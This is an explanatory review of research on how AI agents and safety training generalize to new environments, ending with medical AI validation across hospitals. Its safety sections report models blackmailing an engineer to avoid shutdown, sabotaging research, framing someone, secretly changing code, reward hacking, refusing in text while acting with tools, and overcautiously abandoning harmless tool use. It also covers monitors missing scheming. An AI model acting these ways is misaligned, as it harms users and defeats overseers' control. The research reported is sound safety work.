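When Jha and colleagues trained copies of the agent for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, the copies got better in that kitchen but worse in new ones.

Eighty people also played with the agents, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens. Although the varied-kitchen agent had not trained in these kitchens, it scored higher with human partners than a population-trained agent that had. E3T, which had also trained there, scored highest. But participants rated the varied-kitchen agent as better to cooperate with than E3T, and it collided with them less often. It may have lost points by getting out of people's way.

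The kitchens that Jha and colleagues held out for testing weren't very different from the training ones. The generator took the walls from the five standard kitchens and rearranged the pots, plates and ingredients, so the held-out kitchens had familiar walls. The researchers also compared training in many kitchens with one partner to training in one kitchen with many partners, but they didn't test many of both. They cite earlier work on competitive games in which focusing on one kind of variety could be worse than combining both.

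### Language agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents built on language models start with an advantage over game agents because the text they learned from already describes places like shops and kitchens. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as finding a product on a website. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train each model in one of five text environments, then tested it in all five: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the changes in score, in points out of 100, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

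| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best of the four | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | +12.2 | −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | +18.5 | −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +11.0 | +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | +5.9 | −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | +5.6 | −18.3 |

Scores rose by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments, 15 rose and five fell. The largest gain was in WebShop after training in SearchQA, where the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. The largest loss was also in WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues explain that the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides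 at every step.

Adding a second training environment did not reliably fix this. An agent trained only in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but one trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Training in BabyAI before SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order, perhaps because BabyAI is easier and gives more detailed feedback. Training in all five environments produced good results in all five, but left no unfamiliar environment for testing.

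Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found worse transfer. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory. They trained the model on examples from three of these, then continued with reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. All 12 scores in the other environments fell. For instance, training in ALFWorld raised success there by 60.6 points but lowered it in the laboratory from 18% to 10%. The two studies used different models and environments, so it is hard to tell why transfer was usually slightly positive in the first and negative in the second.

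Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved performance elsewhere better than training in the realistic household environment, so realism did not predict which environments did the least damage. Liu and colleagues observed that the less damaging environments gave the agent more text to read and required longer plans, though they call this evidence from four environments indicative rather than conclusive.

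They then tested the first of these factors by adding irrelevant text to half of the training episodes. An agent looking for an apple might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. Total success in the other environments was 5.7% to 42.5% higher, in relative terms, than after ordinary training. Even so, 14 of the 15 scores were still lower than before reinforcement learning.

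Narrow training can also harm agents that work with images. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that training on geometry problems transferred less than training on any other category tested, and sometimes lowered scores on other tasks. The worst losses occurred when an agent learned a default strategy that was wrong for the new task. Transfer between games with many turns was rarer and more fragile than transfer between single-step problems.

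### How much do extra environments add?

If training in one environment transfers poorly, training in many might work better. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper without experiments of its own. They treat an environment as a set of rules that determines which actions an agent can take, what those actions lead to, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Developers can collect more attempts at the same tasks, set new tasks under the same rules, or change the rules. The paper argues that only changing the rules gives an agent practice in working out how a new environment operates.

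They also propose a minimum test of whether two environments $E$ and $E'$ really differ for an agent:

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of what the agent observes, does and receives over $H$ steps, $\pi$ is a way of behaving, and $D$ measures the distance between two probability distributions. If $d$ is zero, no behaviour under consideration would reveal a difference between the environments, however different their code. A nonzero $d$ doesn't guarantee a useful difference, since two online shops with the same rules but different stock would also have one.

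Zhang and colleagues accept that new tasks under fixed rules may be enough for an agent that will always work in the same setting. They also discuss the objection that agents may overfit to quirks of artificial environments and then fail on real platforms. They reply that artificial environments still let researchers change the rules in a controlled way, which real platforms rarely allow.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the argument most directly. It compares training on 64 variants of one "world", such as a single software repository, with training on eight variants in each of eight worlds, using the same computing power and training signal. Agents trained in one world succeeded at 18.0% of software tasks in new worlds, while those trained in eight succeeded at 26.1%. Training in more worlds also improved results on web tasks and on tasks with apps and tools.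 Changing only the content within the same structure added little. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that robots gained more from new rooms than from extra demonstrations in old ones.

Training on varied problems can also improve performance in a different subject. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 20,000 programming problems of one type with training on 20,000 spread over four types. Training on four types gave better results on mathematics tests, although all the problems were about code.

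Other studies increased the number of environments but isolated its effect less clearly. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from no training environments to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. If the number of training tasks grew too, some of that improvement may have come from the extra data. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing gains, because going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain even if each environment were equally useful.

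Combining environments within a task may matter as much as the number of environments. *CompoWorld* (2026) compares training on two sets of 1,000 recorded task attempts that cover the same number of environments. Each task uses a single environment in one set and several in the other. Training on the combined tasks led to higher scores in all four comparisons, including 33.33 versus 12.83 on the AutomationBench test. On two tests, training on single-environment tasks left the model slightly worse than no extra training. The combined tasks were also more complex, so some of their advantage may come from difficulty rather than variety.

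Adding environments can even make an agent worse at the tasks it trains on. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), which studies agents that handle both images and text, success under familiar conditions peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Each environment supplied 256 training samples in both cases, so the larger set had four times as much data in total. Training on a selected set of environments also produced better results in every test setting than training on the full collection, which contained about 5.7 times as much data.

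## Does safe behaviour carry over to situations that safety training left out?

Developers train language models to behave safely, for example by rewarding them for refusing harmful requests or for telling the truth when a lie would please the user. Until recently, most of this training took place in chat, where a model can do harm only through what it writes. The same models now also work as agents, which can do harm directly if they are able to send payments or delete files. Safety training in chat often fails to prevent such harm. Training on a wider range of situations can help, but in several experiments the quality of the example answers, or the behaviour the developers rewarded, mattered more.

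### From refusing to acting

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse to carry it out with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. The first prompt in each set is an ordinary chat message. The second makes the same request but gives the model tools, such as a function that changes a student's grade, and the third adds pressure to comply. A program checked the model's tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data.

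The five open models tested refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but this doesn't show that it was especially careful, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) reduced the rate from 63% to 39% for the worst model and from 25% to 3% for another.

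The prompts for models with tools also named specific tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording. However, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts identical in a simulated financial system, and giving tools to models that followed the rules in text still caused safety failures. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that models sometimes refused a request in writing while carrying it out with a tool call. This happened in all six models they tested, including 219 times when the system prompt stressed safety.

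Training on written refusals can sometimes prevent harmful tool calls too. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. Three models made fewer harmful tool calls and still used tools for harmless requests. But two others stopped using tools for harmless requests as well, so they had learned to avoid tools in general.

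Refusal is also only part of what makes an agent safe. If a user makes a legitimate request to free up as much disk space as possible, the agent still has to work out which files it shouldn't delete. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested 19 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 144 tasks, mostly of this kind. All 19 models scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut suggests that their developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agentic tasks.

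Plaut then trained four models for safety on half the tasks and tested them on the other half. The models became much safer, and 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness. Safety training in an agentic setting can therefore work well for agents, although the test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. The safer models were also less helpful, even though the training data included examples of agents that were both safe and helpful.

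### Blackmail in tests of Claude 4

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three possible causes: that Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that the behaviour had spread from other parts of the training, or that the safety training had left a gap.

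They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat with no tool use by an agent. They suggested that in a situation this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude.

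The evidence for this diagnosis is mostly indirect. Kutasov and colleagues found that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour and that further reinforcement learning didn't bring it back, which makes the other two explanations less likely. But a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Their most effective remedy used only chat data, so a lack of agentic examples can't be the whole explanation.

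They tested their remedies on "honeypots", scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three of them, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. All the results are for Claude Sonnet 4, and training data is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
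|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with answers that avoid the bad action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first remedy was to train on scenarios close to the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of them and kept only the answers in which the model did nothing wrong. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though training examples so similar to the tests should have made this an easy case.

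The researchers then improved the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it generated them, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed those instructions before training. The model avoided the bad action in both the original and improved answers, but was more likely to explain why in the improved ones. Training on the improved answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

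The last dataset was quite different from the tests, in which the AI faces a dilemma and can act. Here, a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI, which has no tools, for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the tests. It also led to better results on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour.

### Variety or better answers?

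The advice data shows that safe behaviour can carry over from chat to an agent's actions, but it doesn't show that variety was the reason, because the answers were also unusually good. Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave), then rewrote it with the relevant part in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the 22% without any of this training, so the range of dilemmas did little good without the better answers.

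*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports the same explanation with experiments on small models. The models were trained in habits such as mentioning animal welfare when it is relevant. These habits carried over to new situations better when the training included the reason for the behaviour than when it included only examples.

Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly. They started with training environments in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. For some of these, they left the user's message unchanged but added definitions of tools the model never needed and made the system prompts more complex and varied. With these changes, scores on the honeypot tests improved faster during training.

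The size of this effect is unclear from their descriptions. In the introduction they write that the change "substantially reduced" misalignment, but in the results section they call the improvement "small but significant". The second description is safer to rely on because it accompanies the data and refers to how fast the scores improved. The tools and the system prompts also changed together, so we can't tell which mattered. Still, it is notable that tools the model never used could help at all. Liu, Guan and colleagues got a similar result when they added irrelevant text to the training tasks of language agents.

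An earlier Anthropic study from November 2025 also supports broader safety training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that models in the Anthropic study that had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards went on to misbehave in safety tests and realistic agentic tasks. More diverse safety training was one of several remedies that worked.

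### Rewarding good behaviour across domains

Researchers at OpenAI have tested whether good behaviour learned in one subject carries over to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. They generated conversations that put these traits under pressure in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software of 620 busy warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. The model earns reward for finding a less risky plan and stating the remaining risk.

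These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model trained for the same amount of computing time on standard data alone. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other teams or researchers had built separately, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it did better by an average of 9.1 percentage points. It also improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although the added conversations didn't specifically train good behaviour with tools.

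Jagadeesh and colleagues then used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that can't be solved without cheating. In the reverse experiment, they left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health tests.

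Training in a single domain can improve behaviour in many others. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest this happens because seemingly different tests depend partly on the same few tendencies, such as honesty. If so, a developer may not need to cover every domain, because a tendency learned in one can carry over to the rest. The health-only experiment used different tests from the main experiment, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the other eleven domains added.

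A further experiment again showed that varied situations weren't enough on their own. The researchers kept the varied conversations but rewarded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved its results on seven of them.

Some of the gain might come from refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered.

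The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. To check this, the researchers looked separately at 16 tests based on real users' conversations. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points, less than half its average gain across all the tests. That is still an improvement in realistic conditions, but the results don't rule out that recognising tests contributed to the larger overall gain.

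### Training on stories about AI

If models learn to misbehave from stories about dangerous AI, stories about well-behaved AI might have the opposite effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI acting well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a less successful attempt. Midtraining is an extra stage between general pretraining on text and later training for particular skills. The researchers midtrained one version of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action, and another on the same number about AI systems that choose the wrong one. A third version skipped midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

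The effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the version trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. In chat, these two versions scored about the same on most tests. Both did at least as well as the version without midtraining, perhaps because training on any discussion of AI misbehaviour makes a model better at recognising it. When the models acted as agents, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

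The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. One of the few chat tests on which OpenAI's good examples beat its bad ones was a blackmail scenario like Anthropic's. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while Anthropic already saw a clear reduction with 14 million tokens of stories. The content may matter more. Anthropic's documents described the character and principles of a particular assistant, and many of its stories explained the AI's reasons for acting. OpenAI's documents mostly described an AI choosing between two actions, though they also gave reasons. The models and the later training also differed, so this comparison can't show whether the content was responsible.

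### Safety classifiers and unseen failures

Developers often use a second model, called a safety classifier or guard model, to read conversations and flag unsafe ones. These classifiers must also handle situations that their training left out. Commercial classifiers have trained on so many known failures that researchers struggle to find a new type of failure to test them on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on data that excluded seven types of failure. They present the resulting benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

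Each classifier was set to wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. At that setting, a classifier built on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but, on average, only about 31% of unsafe conversations of unseen types.

To see whether more varied training would help, Feng and colleagues added six of the seven types to the training data and tested the classifier on the seventh. Some types resemble each other, so an improvement might mean only that the classifier had seen something similar. For comparison, they also trained six separate classifiers, each with one added type, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If a single classifier trained on all six types catches more than this group does, then training on the mixture has added something beyond what each type adds separately.

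| Unseen type of failure | No added types | Six classifiers, one added type each | One classifier, six added types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming (hiding a harmful plan) | 37% | 58% | 82% |
| Secretly using tools | 3% | 24% | 41% |
| Lying about tools that failed or don't exist | 1% | 28% | 31% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Steering users into harming themselves | 83% | 91% | 89% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) | 46% | 69% | 61% |
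| Insecure computer code | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Variety helped a lot with catching scheming and secret tool use, but it made little difference for several other types of behaviour, and the combined classifier did worse than the group on jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models of different sizes. In all six, the combined classifier was better than the group at catching scheming but worse, sometimes only slightly, at catching attempts to steer users into harm.

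The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combined classifier, which could wrongly flag only 1% of safe conversations. Each member of the group could also flag 1%, so together they could flag up to 6%. But there is also some evidence that adding the six other types can do harm, since in two of the six models it made the classifier worse at catching this steering.

A developer can also look for unfamiliar conversations directly. Feng and colleagues added a detector that measures how far the classifier's internal representation of a conversation lies from those of its training examples. This raised the average share of unseen failures caught from about 31% to about 38%. But the detector also wrongly flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, because the training examples were in English. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data cut that rate to 7.6%. A few examples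 from a new setting can therefore help a lot, once the developer knows that the setting exists.

### When the same property helps and harms

Something that makes a model safer in one environment can make it more dangerous in another. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments. In the first, the model acts as a therapist or life coach. In the second, it is a general assistant, and users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking to lose weight. In the third, it discusses politics. Each model earned reward for pleasing simulated users, half of whom preferred answers that were bad for them or that echoed their politics. The researchers measured how much more often each model gave such answers to these users than to the others.

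In the therapy environment, larger models tended to behave better. The rank correlation between a model's size and its harmful behaviour was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model was less harmful than every smaller one. In the other two environments, larger models tended to behave worse, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. A developer who had tested only in the therapy environment would have concluded that choosing a larger model reduces the risk.

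To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general assistant step by step to make it more like the therapist. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and worse behaviour. The pattern came close to the therapy environment's only when they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how users wrote. The researchers suggest that larger models respond better to clear signs that they should be careful, but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs, such as a user's wish for approval.

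In the therapy environment, two models with about 7 billion parameters but without chat and safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, so size alone did not protect them. The protection seems to have come from safety training, but whether larger models benefited from that training depended on the environment.

The models are small and the simulated users are a crude substitute for people, so the exact correlations may not hold for current systems. The reversal is still a reason not to extrapolate from one environment to another, even when the two look similar, as they do here: the therapist and the general assistant both talk to someone who is considering something harmful.

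### What a good test score leaves open

Suppose a model never resorts to blackmail in 1,000 independent runs of a test. If its true rate of blackmail in that test were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$(1 - p)^{1000}.$$

This falls below 5% when $p$ is more than about 0.3%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. But the calculation applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Running the same scenario another million times would give a more precise estimate for that scenario but no information about fraud or sabotage.

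A test becomes even less informative if the developer trains on situations like it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to its honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenarios. *AM-Bench* (2026), a separate set of agent tests, found aligned behaviour with complete reasoning in 99.5% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. The models differ in other ways too, but Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate clearly didn't mean it was equally safe elsewhere.

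Researchers also keep finding new failures. After Anthropic reported progress on the original blackmail test, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, explored other simulated deployments with models from six developers. Some agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, or coached people to disclose confidential information. These simulations can't show how often such failures would happen in real use, because the researchers deliberately looked for scenarios that produced them. They do show that progress on the blackmail test hadn't eliminated harmful behaviour in other situations.

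Models that score equally well can also respond differently to further training. When Eshuijs and colleagues trained models in the therapy environment, three models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no extra harmful behaviour towards vulnerable users at first. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model had become more harmful than two smaller ones, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models remained much safer. Most of the seven standard safety benchmarks they checked didn't predict which models would become harmful either. The main exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but it predicted harm strongly only for the general assistant.

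Developers can make a good score more informative by keeping the test unlike the training data. This is one reason Kutasov and colleagues preferred training on the advice conversations to training on scenarios close to the tests. Both reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, but a model trained only on giving advice has to apply what it learned to a different kind of situation to pass.

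## What happens when medical AI moves to new hospitals, patients and users?

Medicine provides the best evidence on how AI systems perform in new environments in actual use. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits, such as which blood tests their doctors order. They also record what happened to each patient, so researchers can check a model's predictions against the outcomes. They commonly do this through external validation, testing a model on data from a site that didn't supply its training data. Most of these tests use stored records, though, so they show whether a model would have been right but not whether staff could have used it.

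Many of the studies measure performance by AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks patients. If we pick at random one patient who has the condition and one who doesn't, the AUROC is the probability that the model gives the first a higher score. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still overstate everyone's risk.

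### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

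About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore do well by working out where an X-ray came from. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and simply gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score. If a share $p$ of the X-rays with pneumonia and a share $q$ of the others come from Mount Sinai, the rule's AUROC is

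$$\frac{1 + p - q}{2}.$$

Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the other X-rays came from Mount Sinai, so a rule that simply ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every X-ray from the other hospital would have an AUC of 0.86. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, because it gives every patient there the same score.

Networks can easily learn to tell where an X-ray came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then trained a network to detect pneumonia, using X-rays selected so that the disease was equally common in both collections, and it did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one collection as in the other, the score on familiar hospitals rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. Pooling the data had created a spurious correlation between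 hospital and pneumonia, and the extra accuracy came from recognising the hospital.

### How much do models lose?

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed studies that tested diagnostic models for CT and MRI scans both where the models were developed and elsewhere. They screened 318 records and found only six suitable studies. They excluded 211 records for lacking external validation, although they had searched for studies that included it.

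The median loss of AUROC in these studies was about 0.03. The largest drop on any measure was in a model for detecting neck fractures. In a group of older patients, it still caught 86% of fractures, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so it wrongly flagged 30% of patients without a fracture, up from 6%. Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity falls most when models move, but this rests mainly on the fracture study, which had only 50 patients without fractures. Only four of the six studies report specificity in both settings, and in the other three it rose twice and fell once, by one point.

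Suleman and colleagues cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms with more worrying results. In that review, 81% of the algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC. So a typical model may lose little performance, but a hospital can't assume that its own model is typical.

The best-known case of poor transfer is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan. At the standard alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for every correct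 one. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives the same percentages.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with more than 900,000 cases and finds an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is no better than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's figures.

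Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in live use on about 227,000 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. For the comparison below, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

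| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | AUROC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. But the new version's thresholds varied widely even after local tuning. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet four in five of its alerts were false. Oregon's alerts were more often right despite a lower AUROC, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Label shift had the same effect in the example of one test in two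 clinics.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its design. For instance, the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise after a doctor had already begun to suspect an infection. The results for the new version also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available.

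Even so, the second version shows that a hospital does not have to accept worse performance from a model developed elsewhere if it can adapt the model to its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

A model may also be moved between continents. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, of a model for identifying high-risk pregnancies. The researchers trained the model on simple measurements from Asian datasets, such as blood pressure, blood glucose and temperature, then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

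AUROC fell from 0.964 in the original data to 0.865 in Nigeria. The model still ranked women by risk well, but its performance dropped seriously on other measures. With the threshold set to correctly classify 80% of low-risk women, it caught 95.7% of high-risk women in the original data and 74.5% in Nigeria, so the share it missed rose about sixfold, from 4.3% to 25.5%. Its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and how often the outcome occurred, rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points.

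The model did worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC in this group was 0.581, and it wrongly flagged two thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Because the group was small, the AUROC is uncertain, with a range of 0.430 to 0.732, so the model's performance may have been anywhere from no better than chance to mediocre.

Performance in Nigeria also depended on the training data. Models trained on one public dataset had an AUROC of 0.920 there, while models trained on another had 0.816. Yesil also reports that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, kept more of its performance in Nigeria than the complex combination of models did. A hospital that chose by scores on the original data could easily have picked the wrong model.

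### Do more hospitals solve the problem?

One remedy for a model that struggles at a new hospital is to add that hospital's data to the training set. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four large public collections of chest X-rays, three from the United States and one from Spain. They trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both on new X-rays from the two sources. With nine diagnostic labels, this gave 108 comparisons.

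Worst-group accuracy here means the lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. The test favoured the extra data, since half the test hospitals had supplied it.

Adding a second hospital's data also increased the number of training images, which could have hidden some of the harm. So Compton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of images held fixed. Adding the second hospital then lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of cases.

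Compton and colleagues trace the harm to the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one of their collections and 1.3% in another. If a network learns to rate X-rays from the first collection as more likely to show pneumonia, its accuracy will rise for pneumonia patients in the first collection and healthy patients in the second, but fall for healthy patients in the first and, more dangerously, for pneumonia patients in the second. Learning better signs of the disease itself shouldn't reduce accuracy for any of these groups. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy changed the way this shortcut would change it.

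A lower alert threshold might correct some of this harm, because a network trained mostly on healthy patients becomes less likely to report any disease. Most of the diseases were rare in at least one collection, and worst-group accuracy was low even for diseases that were relatively easy to spot. The median was 36% for an enlarged heart and only 16% for pneumonia. Consistent with this, adding a hospital's data did harm more often when that hospital had a smaller share of ill patients. Compton and colleagues tried discarding X-rays until each disease was equally common at both hospitals. This often helped, but the balanced data sometimes gave worse results than data from one hospital alone.

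Training on more sites had a clearer benefit in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Training it on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04, both at the five academic hospitals and at the two community hospitals.

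But the gain depended on which data the researchers used and when. Training a model further on growing amounts of community-hospital data worsened its results at academic hospitals. One academic hospital had its best results when the researchers left a particular other hospital out of the training data. Those two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in a diagnostic group made up mainly of people receiving palliative care, and the model was least accurate for that group. Models moved from academic to community hospitals without a detectable shift, but not from community to academic hospitals.

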